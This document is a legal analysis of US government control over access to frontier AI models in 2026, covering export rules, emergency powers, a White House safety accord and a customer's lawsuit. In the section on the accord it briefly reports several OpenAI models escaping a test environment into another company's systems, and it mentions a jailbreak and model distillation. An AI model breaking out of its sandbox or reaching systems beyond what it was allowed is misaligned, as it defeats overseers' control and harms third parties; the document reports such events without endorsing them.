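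The opinions bind BIS less firmly than the industry might wish. Under section 734.3(d), nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is "subject to the EAR". But BIS should explain why it is abandoning such an old position, and Lutnick did not do so in his letter.

The EAR also exempt published technology and software, which section 734.7 defines as material available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example through a library, an open website or a subscription that anyone can buy. The Harvard essay presents this as a plausible exemption for Anthropic. The argument is weak if "Fable 5" means the model itself, because its weights are private.

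If Commerce treats every answer as a release of the model, then Anthropic had been releasing it to almost anyone who would pay, which arguably amounts to publication. Commerce could respond that Anthropic excluded some countries and restricted what customers did with the answers. Either way, the publication exemption would not cover Mythos 5, which only chosen partners could use.

### Four cases

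The table assumes that a letter like Lutnick's is in force and that the model's weights are subject to the EAR.

| Case | Does an export of the model take place? | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| A French engineer copies or inspects the weights at an office in California | Yes, a deemed export to France | Fairly high |
| A Brazilian student in Ohio sends a prompt | No | Fairly high |
| A designer in Nairobi sends a prompt to a server in Virginia | Probably not, though a particular answer might be an export of technology | Moderate |
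| A data centre in Frankfurt receives a copy of the weights and runs the model | Yes | Very high |

The French engineer has access to the model's weights, which Rozenshtein considers the clearest fit for export controls. Some doubt remains because weights resemble object code in that computers run them and people cannot read them. If a court accepted that comparison, giving the engineer the weights would not be a deemed export. BIS took the opposite view in January 2025, when it listed weights as technology. A foreign colleague who only types questions into Claude is in the same position as the student in Ohio, so the ban on Anthropic's foreign staff was probably sound for some of them but not for others.

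Nothing leaves the country when the Brazilian student sends a prompt, so Commerce would have to show a release to treat it as an export, but the model's answer reveals nothing about how the model works. Access and release are different under the EAR, so the law firm Steptoe went too far when it wrote in June that giving a foreigner access to a controlled product inside the United States counts as an export.

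The designer in Nairobi is a harder case because the answer does cross the border. The exclusion of object code doesn't apply here either, because it covers only deemed exports. But the designer receives a few paragraphs of text while the model stays in Virginia. Commerce might argue that a customer's login is a software licence key, which section 734.19 puts under the same controls as the software it unlocks. The comparison is strained because a licence key normally activates a copy that the customer has, and an Anthropic customer never gets a copy. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* nonetheless advised companies to find and consider blocking any of their software that sent requests to the two models. This was prudent given the possible fines, but it does not establish that each request was an export.

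Sending the weights to Frankfurt is a transmission out of the United States in the ordinary sense. Section 734.18 exempts unclassified technology that stays encrypted from end to end, if no third party has the means to decrypt it and the sender does not deliberately store it in an arms-embargoed country. That exemption could cover a backup that stays encrypted, but it would not cover weights that a foreign operator decrypts to run the model.

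### Distillation and dangerous answers

The government's best reply on access is that models can be distilled, meaning that someone can send a model a huge number of questions and use the answers to train another model to imitate it. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way. Commerce can argue that keeping the weights on a server protects very little if a competitor can acquire much of a model's ability through its answers.

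The Harvard essay answers the distillation argument by citing the rule on object code. Engineers can recover source code from object code with enough work, but BIS does not treat every transfer of object code as a release of the source code. Distillation also takes a great many answers, which is a reason to check customers who send requests in bulk rather than stop the designer in Nairobi from asking one question. In any case, the officials who confronted Anthropic in June were mainly talking about a jailbreak, not distillation.

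Rozenshtein also suggests that some of a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, whether a person or a machine wrote it. BIS already controls technology for developing "intrusion software", programs that get past a computer's defences. If Fable 5 gave a user in Russia detailed instructions for building such a program, the user would clearly have received them, and there would be no need to decide whether the model itself had been released.

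This theory is stronger than the one about distillation, but it covers only some of a model's answers. A translated letter or a spreadsheet formula is not technology for anything on the control list. The controls on intrusion software also have exceptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks, which would protect much defensive work. Public information falls outside the EAR, and some of the flaws in Amazon's test came from public records. Lutnick restricted the models as a whole without identifying any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

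Rozenshtein argues that Commerce could justify a ban on all foreign access only by claiming that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers. The ban's legality therefore depends on how serious the jailbreak was, and the public evidence that it was serious is weak. A temporary block on hacking-related requests from abroad would have been much easier to defend.

Some practitioners are more sympathetic to the government. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds its case persuasive because export controls have always covered intangible technology, and because officials who fear a leak should stop it first and argue about the details later. This is a convincing argument that BIS needs a fast tool, but it leaves open whether answering a prompt is an export, and BIS must still use that tool within the definition of an export.

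### The listed control that nobody enforced

Commerce would have had a firmer basis for controlling at least the weights if it had kept the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule mainly set worldwide licensing requirements for advanced chips. It also put model weights on the control list for the first time, under code 4E091, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

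The listing covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Biden's reporting rule, but exempted openly available weights. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could still export the listed weights without a licence, except to arms-embargoed countries. BIS also claimed jurisdiction over some weights produced abroad on advanced chips under American export controls, including later fine-tuned versions.

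On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". BIS had not repealed the rule, though many people wrote that it was gone. GAO concluded in May 2026 that it remained legally in effect until BIS finished the repeal, and the listing was still in the EAR in August. So when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the control on model weights was still in the regulations, but his department had told its officials not to enforce it.

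Relying on the rule would likely have embarrassed him, and it would not have given him what he wanted. It applied to weights and did not mention remote use, and its exception for American companies would have let Anthropic send weights to most friendly countries. BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, so the list should no longer have an entry for model weights. BIS could quickly create one through a temporary category for items not yet classified, which Mayer Brown suggests for models above a published technical threshold. All developers would then know what was covered, but the definition of an export would not change.

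### Why emergency powers fit poorly

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the main alternative. After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, a president can use it to regulate many transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury Department uses it to impose sanctions, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. Under IEEPA, the government would not have to show that anything had been exported.

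But Congress exempted the cross-border exchange of informational materials, such as books, films and news, from IEEPA through the Berman Amendment. Answers from an AI model are mostly text, so a customer could argue that the exemption covers them. In 2020, two federal judges blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok partly because of this exemption. The government's best counterargument is that the Treasury has traditionally protected only materials that already exist, while a model writes each answer on request.

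The Harvard Law Review essay adds that an existing emergency order from 2019 on information technology is a poor fit, because it concerns technology coming into the United States from foreign adversaries, whereas Anthropic was selling an American service to the rest of the world. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. A new emergency order could address some of these difficulties. It would be most convincing if it named particular countries or organisations, because a ban on serving all foreigners would be hard to present as a response to a specific foreign threat.

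### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a more direct solution. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access under ECRA, with licences and penalties like those for exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Its supporters were mainly worried about Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centres. Two Republican and two Democratic senators are sponsoring the Senate version.

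The bill counts against Lutnick's position, because Congress would have little reason to give BIS power over remote access if BIS already had it. Courts hesitate to draw conclusions from bills that have not passed, since legislators sometimes only want to clarify an existing power. But as WilmerHale points out, BIS itself had urged Congress to pass the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the authority. Kessler sounded much more confident after the Anthropic letter. He told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in Trump's June order.

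In November BIS acted without the bill, though only on chips. Under its new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips abroad if it knows the chips will give companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries remote access to a large amount of computing power. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also applies when the computing power is used to train or supply models for those companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

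WilmerHale thinks BIS may be reading ECRA too broadly here too, because the rule effectively regulates a service. BIS still has a stronger legal case than it did in June, because the chips are exported physical items and BIS has long set conditions on how foreign buyers use such items. A model that runs on a server in Virginia has not left the country, so the rule does not appear to cover the designer in Nairobi.

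The Senate had not passed the Remote Access Security Act by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Even if the bill becomes law, BIS will need a valid control on the model itself, because the bill covers remote access to items already under export control.

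## Requests, accords and government say over customers

Officials can sometimes influence who uses a model without an export rule, because developers often change their plans when the White House asks. In 2026 such requests affected the first customers of at least two frontier models. These requests are harder to study than licence requirements because officials seldom publish them and many accounts come from anonymous sources.

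### The plan to widen access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview when it announced the model on 7 April 2026. Later that month it proposed adding roughly 70 more, and administration officials told the company they opposed the plan, according to *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. The Journal's unnamed sources said that officials were worried about security. Some officials also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own work, a concern that a large customer might have about any product, even a harmless one.

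No official has confirmed on the record that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos. The closest to a first-hand source is an administration official who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously, cited in *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026). Anthropic declined to comment. Officials very probably did object, since two news organisations had the story and nobody denied it. They also had some reason to worry about security, because a small group of unauthorised users had got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

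The objection may not have stopped anything. Herrera and Nolan report that by June the administration had approved 111 organisations for Mythos, close to the 120 or so that Anthropic had wanted in April. Officials may have relented, or Anthropic may have replaced some of the organisations on its list.

### The request to OpenAI

The limited launch of GPT-5.6 is much better documented because OpenAI itself confirmed the government's request. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, that it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and described the first users as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". It added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It had agreed to the request because it thought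 doing so was the best route to a general release within weeks.

The word "shared" leaves open whether officials could reject a name. Altman was more explicit in a memo to his staff, writing that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The Information reported the memo, and Gold (2026) quotes it in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Gold's own source, a single unnamed person, also described the partners as government-approved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, adds that the request came out of talks with two White House offices and that Commerce Secretary Lutnick later phoned Altman to warn him against going ahead without approval from more agencies.

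Officials probably approved OpenAI's customers. Altman's memo is good evidence of this because he was describing his own company's arrangement to the people who had to carry it out, and it fits the clearance messages among ONCD's withheld records, which begin on 25 June. The account of Lutnick's call is weaker because it depends on one outlet's reporting.

### Approval of later partners

In July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws with private companies. A few days later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the White House would use the programme to decide which companies could get access to new models. One of its unnamed sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit approval for the partners in their cybersecurity programmes. Constantin's *The White House is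 now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) presents this as settled, but relies on CNBC's sources.

A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". This may be literally true, since a company that agrees to an official's request to leave out a customer has made the decision itself. But an office that sends out lists of "cleared" partners is doing something very similar to approving them.

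Foreign customers are in the weakest position. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that the administration was keeping the most powerful models from American allies. By then Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply them, so if it still excluded a British bank or a Japanese utility because officials wanted it to, it was following a request rather than the letter of 12 June.

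No developer has publicly agreed, as a general rule, to let the government approve its customers. The table separates what companies or the government have confirmed from other reports.

| Developer | Confirmed | Leaks and unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Limited Mythos 5 in late June to US institutions on a Commerce Department list, while export controls applied | Officials opposed its April plan for Mythos Preview; later partners need approval |
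| OpenAI | Limited the GPT-5.6 preview at the government's request and shared the partners' names | Officials approved each customer |
| Google | Gave officials early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber | Nothing about approval of customers |
| Meta | Nothing about approval of customers | Officials pressed it in June to submit models for testing |

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both develop AI models. The Accord is one page long and covers how companies supervise their own models. It does not give officials a say over release dates or customers.

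The signatories agreed to four layers of control, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment. Finally, an independent committee of the board will receive reports from everyone involved and ensure that the company acts on them.

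The promise about hacking came after OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had got out of what it thought was an isolated test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, blame the people who switched off safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly, and reject the idea that the models "went rogue". If they are right, internal controls are a sensible remedy, because the failure happened inside the company before any customer was involved.

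The Accord provides no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Each company can choose its own auditor, so two auditors could approve very different standards of safety. The Accord says only that it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law as the technology develops.

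The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns and reports that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. An invitation from the president does not remove this risk. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price fixing by showing that officials had tacitly approved of it. Courts are usually more tolerant of joint safety standards than of price fixing, but an agreement to delay new models would be harder to defend.

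### What the companies promised in December

Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December and announced four milestones, according to CNA.

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that monitor models' alignment and keep them from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
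| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

The dates make it easier to notice when a company has done nothing, but are less useful for judging whether it has done the work well. A company could hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit, and the committee's date is only an aim. The milestones include no duty to publish the auditors' findings, so the public may learn that all six companies hired auditors without learning whether any passed.

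### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, five days after the signing. Jay Clayton chairs it. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's risk memorandum against Anthropic. Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are members, and David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

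These names and the group's tasks come from a charter that Hindustan Times describes from other media reports, because the White House had released few details. The Force is to examine risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply, and threats from biological weapons. It will also consider whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic promised some of this reporting in June, but a legal duty would also cover its competitors.

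The Force has 120 days to send Trump a report on these risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the Accord's last milestone. If it began with the charter, the report is due later.

Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, criticised the Force for lacking a durable strategy backed by Congress. Clayton expects oversight to develop through dialogue and has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk. The comparison supports Trahan's criticism better than Clayton's plan. Banks take informal advice from the Federal Reserve seriously partly because Congress has given it the power to examine them and penalise unsafe practices. The Force has no such power over AI developers.

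### Why developers agree

Developers cooperate partly because they fear a binding order. When OpenAI began its limited preview, Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks, so Altman knew how badly a dispute with the government could go. Companies were already worried in early May, when sources at leading developers told Axios they were cooperating with the White House. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributed this partly to their wish to avoid "more draconian steps". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes Anthropic as the public example of what the US government can do.

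A sudden shutdown would be especially costly for a company about to go public. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Anthropic, valued at more than $900 billion, was among the large AI startups planning to do so. It would have to tell investors that the Commerce Department could take its best products off the market in an afternoon by sending a letter.

Federal contracts give officials further influence. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* argues that most companies chose to sign testing agreements after seeing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. This is plausible, though the article offers no evidence from the companies. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that in June the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's civilian purchasing, was considering privacy and security standards for language models that process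 government data. Such standards are normal in software purchasing, but they also give suppliers another reason to stay on good terms with the government.

The FTC's inquiry puts pressure on companies whether or not they sell to the government. On 30 September, the day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, and it can demand documents and sworn answers before accusing a company of wrongdoing. Because Ferguson helps lead both the FTC and the Force, a developer under investigation may hesitate to refuse a request from the Force. There is no public evidence that he has offered anyone leniency in return for cooperation.

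The FTC could also make the Accord partly enforceable. If a company falsely tells the public that an independent auditor checks its models, it may have engaged in a deceptive practice, which federal law prohibits. The agency has brought many such cases against companies that broke their privacy promises.

Companies have reasons to want the government involved. A developer that has consulted officials about a release can say so if criminals later misuse the model, but this protects it only to a limited extent as long as the White House insists that companies make the decisions. The Accord may also reassure customers while requiring little of companies. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended.

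Meta's conduct suggests that a company can put off a request for some time. In June, officials asked Meta by email to submit its models for review, according to four people cited in a New York Times report that Guldogan (2026) summarises in *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*. Meta was then the only major American developer without a testing agreement. No punishment is publicly known, and three months later Meta signed the Accord alongside its competitors.

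Making requests also hurts officials politically. Sacks had defended the action against Fable 5, but after the request to OpenAI he warned against abandoning Trump's pro-innovation strategy, writing, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril" (quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). In July he called the Chinese model Kimi K3 "concerning" and argued that other countries would not follow American rules. An administration that wants to win a race with China cannot hold back American companies for long without upsetting some of its supporters.

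### When a request becomes coercion

Officials may try to persuade a company to do something they could not order it to do, but they violate the First Amendment if they use threats to suppress speech. The Supreme Court explained the difference in two cases about private intermediaries, a book distributor and a group of insurers.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent a distributor lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission had no power to ban a book or punish a seller. It thanked the distributor in advance for his cooperation, but reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions and that the police had the lists. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask the distributor what he had done. The distributor withdrew the books, and four publishers sued. The Court ruled for the publishers because the distributor had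 not acted voluntarily. It added that officials may consult a business informally if they are genuinely helping it comply with a valid law.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that after a school shooting in 2018, New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would go easy on unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held unanimously that officials may criticise a group and urge others to avoid it, but may not threaten a business with their legal powers in order to punish or suppress the group's speech. Showing that some of the insurance was illegal would not be enough to justify such a threat.

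Lower courts consider four factors in such cases: the official's words and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned harmful consequences. The Supreme Court accepted these factors as a useful guide. No single factor decides the case.

OpenAI's published account of the GPT-5.6 request contains no threat or harsh language, which favours the government. The two White House offices that reportedly made the request do not regulate AI developers, but the Commerce Department has power over exports and had just used it against OpenAI's closest competitor. OpenAI thought cooperation was its best route to a general release, so it may have expected trouble if it refused. But a company could think the same about cooperating with a polite request from officials who needed time to understand a new model.

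On the confirmed facts alone, a court would probably call the request persuasion. The reported call from Lutnick could change that, because he had signed the letter to Anthropic and could have sent OpenAI a similar one. If he mentioned export controls, or if Altman reasonably took his warning to refer to them, the request would look much more like the notices in Rhode Island.

Even then, OpenAI would have to show that the government was trying to suppress speech. The Rhode Island commission disliked the books' content, and Vullo allegedly wanted to punish the NRA for its views. Officials seem to have worried that people could use GPT-5.6 to harm computer networks, and nothing public suggests that they objected to any opinion in its output. A First Amendment claim would be much stronger if officials had cleared the president's supporters as customers and rejected his critics.

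## Challenging an access restriction in court

OpenAI went along with the request about GPT-5.6, and Anthropic obeyed the letter of 12 June, so neither developer asked a judge whether officials had the power they claimed. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, did so on 23 June 2026, when it sued the government in federal court in Washington. Seven days later the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, which left little for a judge to decide.

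### What Legion asked for

Legion is an American company, but its software team includes Canadians who work from Canada (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). Legion told the court that it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5 and needed the model to build and run its platform (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could not regain the competitive position it was losing. It asked the judge to set the letter aside (CNA, *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*). It also said it would seek a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the letter while the case continued.

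Legion alleged that the letter exceeded ECRA and IEEPA and violated the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how federal agencies make decisions and how people can challenge those decisions. Harvard Law Review notes that part of the complaint relies on IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. Lutnick had not cited IEEPA, so this argument would matter mainly if government lawyers turned to emergency powers to defend him.

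The government had not responded by 24 June, and no answer or ruling is publicly known.

### Who can sue

To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must show that it has a concrete injury, that the defendant caused the injury, and that a ruling would probably remedy it.

| Plaintiff | Harm it could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Lost sales, the cost of complying, the threat of penalties | Little on standing, but it needs the same officials' goodwill for later models |
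| American customer | Loss of a service it had paid for | The developer switched the service off, not the government |
| Foreign employee in the United States | Loss of a tool needed for the job | Must show real damage to the work, not just inconvenience |
| Customer abroad | Loss of the service | Generally has no rights under the US Constitution |

The fact that Anthropic itself switched off the service would probably not prevent an American customer from suing. Courts accept indirect harm if the government's action predictably caused it. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge the approval of emissions rules that applied only to carmakers, because cleaner cars would burn less fuel. Anthropic's reaction was at least as predictable, because the company faced heavy penalties and could not check its users' citizenship. Legion also had an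 advantage over an all-American company because the letter directly covered its Canadian developers, who would have lost Fable 5 even if Anthropic had found a way to keep serving Americans. But Legion would have had trouble showing injury from the controls on Mythos 5, because its contract was for Fable 5.

Foreign companies can argue in court that an official exceeded the authority granted by a statute. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile maker, made this argument after BIS restricted exports to it over alleged forced labour. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the restriction. The Fable shutdown also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web. But a government body is more likely to object through diplomatic channels than to sue.

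### What happens once the order is lifted

A court normally dismisses a case as moot when it can no longer grant the plaintiff any useful relief. Once Legion regained access to Fable 5, an injunction against the June letter would no longer have helped it. Two exceptions might allow such a case to continue.

Under one exception, a defendant cannot end a case just by stopping the disputed conduct if it remains free to start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken an American off its No Fly List and declared that, on current information, it would not put him back. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this did not end the case, because the government had not shown that it would keep him off the list if he did the same things again. A challenger to the Anthropic letter could point out that the Commerce Department never conceded any legal error, and that Under Secretary Kessler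 later told Congress BIS still had tools to limit the spread of models. The government would answer that it lifted the controls because Anthropic had fixed the fault.

The other exception covers short-lived orders that are likely to affect the same plaintiff again. The Supreme Court has treated two years as too short for full review, so an 18-day order is easily short enough. Recurrence is harder to prove. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop officials from doing this to another company, "like OpenAI", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. That is a sensible policy concern, but the exception requires a reasonable expectation that Legion itself will be harmed again. Anthropic could show a risk of recurrence more easily than any one customer, because it keeps releasing new frontier models.

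A claim for money would survive the end of the order, but it would probably fail. The government is immune from most claims for damages unless Congress has agreed to them. Legion could argue that the government had taken its contract rights and owed it compensation under the Fifth Amendment, but *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) is a serious obstacle. Omnia had a contract to buy steel at a low price, and during the First World War the government took the steelmaker's entire output. The Court held that the government had frustrated Omnia's contract but had not taken it, and so owed Omnia nothing.

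### What Congress exempted from review

Congress made export orders unusually hard to challenge. Section 4821(a) of title 50 exempts functions under ECRA from the APA's main provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. Someone suing most other agencies could argue under the APA that officials should have invited comments, failed to explain their decision or acted arbitrarily. A court will not hear those APA arguments against an export control, so Legion's APA claim was probably its weakest. According to the National Academies, the Export Administration Act of 1979 gave the Commerce Department similar protection and was the only major export-control statute to do so.

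The exemption has some gaps. BIS must still offer a formal hearing before imposing most civil penalties. The exemption also does not cover the Freedom of Information Act (section 552 of title 5), though ECRA keeps much licensing information confidential.

A plaintiff can still argue either that an official exceeded his statutory powers, known as an ultra vires claim, or that he violated the Constitution. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a dismissed CIA employee to pursue constitutional claims even though Congress had barred review under the APA, because courts require very clear language before concluding that Congress has barred such claims. Legion named Lutnick as a defendant, which helps because the government's immunity does not normally protect an official who exceeds his authority.

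An ultra vires claim is difficult to win. In *Federal Express v. Department of Commerce* (2022), FedEx argued that BIS could not penalise it for unknowingly helping customers break export rules. The D.C. Circuit agreed to hear the claim despite section 4821 but ruled for BIS. A challenger must show that the agency plainly exceeded a clear limit set by Congress, and FedEx had not done so. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

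### Loper Bright and its limits

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a forty-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute and told judges to decide for themselves what the statute means. The ruling appears to help a developer considerably. If a judge interpreted ECRA independently, the developer would have a good argument that answering a prompt is not an export.

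Judges may still give weight to an agency's view if it is persuasive. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how AI licensing rules would fare in court, lists the factors: how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning is, and whether it has been consistent. Lutnick's letter does badly on all of these. He did not explain why remote use is an export, and BIS had told cloud companies for years that renting out computing power was not one.

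However, the Court based *Loper Bright* on a provision of the APA that section 4821 makes inapplicable to export controls. The developer could reply that judges decided what the law meant long before Congress passed the APA, as Chief Justice John Roberts emphasised in his opinion. But the *FedEx* test would still apply. A judge who found the question close, but thought the developer's reading slightly better, could rule for the developer under *Loper Bright* and for the government under *FedEx*. This difference in standards is probably the biggest obstacle to a case that looks strong on the text of the law.

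A challenger would therefore do better to find an explicit instruction from Congress. One candidate is section 4817, which requires public notice and comment in the process of identifying emerging technologies. The APA exemption does not remove this requirement, because ECRA itself imposes it. The government could answer that Lutnick also relied on the military-intelligence rule, which has no such requirement, and that he needed only one valid basis. The challenger would then have to show that a power over "specific exports" cannot cover every foreigner in the world. That is a good argument, but the phrase comes from a regulation, and a judge may be less willing to treat a departure from BIS's own rules as a plain violation of a limit set by Congress.

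### Major questions and the tariff ruling

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make a decision of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court relied on it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to strike down a plan that would have moved electricity generation away from coal. Mark and Scher have no doubt that a federal licensing scheme for AI models would trigger the doctrine, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They conclude that no agency has the power to restrict access to models over the internet. However, they were writing about a general approval scheme, and they mention the Export Administration Regulations only in passing.

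In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), an educational toy company and other importers challenged tariffs that Trump had imposed under IEEPA. That statute lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency, and the government argued that this included taxing them. The Supreme Court rejected that argument 6–3. Roberts and two other justices relied partly on the major questions doctrine, while the other three in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The dissenters argued that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs.

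A developer could use the ruling to argue that officials may not read a sweeping new power into a familiar word. If "export" covered every answer to a foreigner, the Commerce Department could shut down almost any American online service it considered dangerous. The government would reply that tariffs are taxes, which the Constitution assigns to Congress, whereas Congress expressly gave the executive power over exports. It could add that Lutnick restricted two products from one company for less than three weeks. This reply is fairly convincing as a defense of a single letter, but would be much less convincing if every developer permanently needed permission to serve foreign customers.

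The Defense Production Act would not be an easy substitute. Mark and Scher accept that the Act, read generously, might let a president require cloud providers to prioritize customers the government had vetted. But they think a president who used it to restrict access to a model would run a high risk of losing in court.

### National security and secret evidence

Judges are reluctant to second-guess officials about national security threats. They defer most on predictions, such as how likely a foreign military is to obtain a model and how it might use it. They have less reason to defer on what a statute means, so a challenger is better off arguing about what "export" means than about how dangerous the jailbreak was, even though the public evidence on the jailbreak favours Anthropic.

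The government may also show a judge classified evidence that the other side never sees. The D.C. Circuit allowed this in *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), where it upheld the revocation of two foreign pilots' licences based partly on a secret file. The Supreme Court, however, declined to consider the classified material the government had submitted when it upheld the law against TikTok's Chinese ownership in January 2025.

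Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that officials never published a specific security finding to justify the Anthropic letter. In court, they might have given a judge the National Security Agency's assessment of Amazon's report, or intelligence about the suspected Chinese group. Anthropic knew the model and had tested the technique, so it could have answered much of the technical evidence without seeing it. It could have done little to rebut intelligence on foreign users, and Legion could not have rebutted either kind of evidence.

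### Speech

A First Amendment challenge could focus on the model or on its answers. Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights, which are instructions to a machine. They expect courts to protect a model's answers as the speech of the person using it, much as they protect speech that someone pays to amplify. The Supreme Court has also recognised a right to receive information, even from foreign propagandists. A lawyer who uses Fable 5 to draft a brief therefore has a plausible claim, whether or not the model itself is protected.

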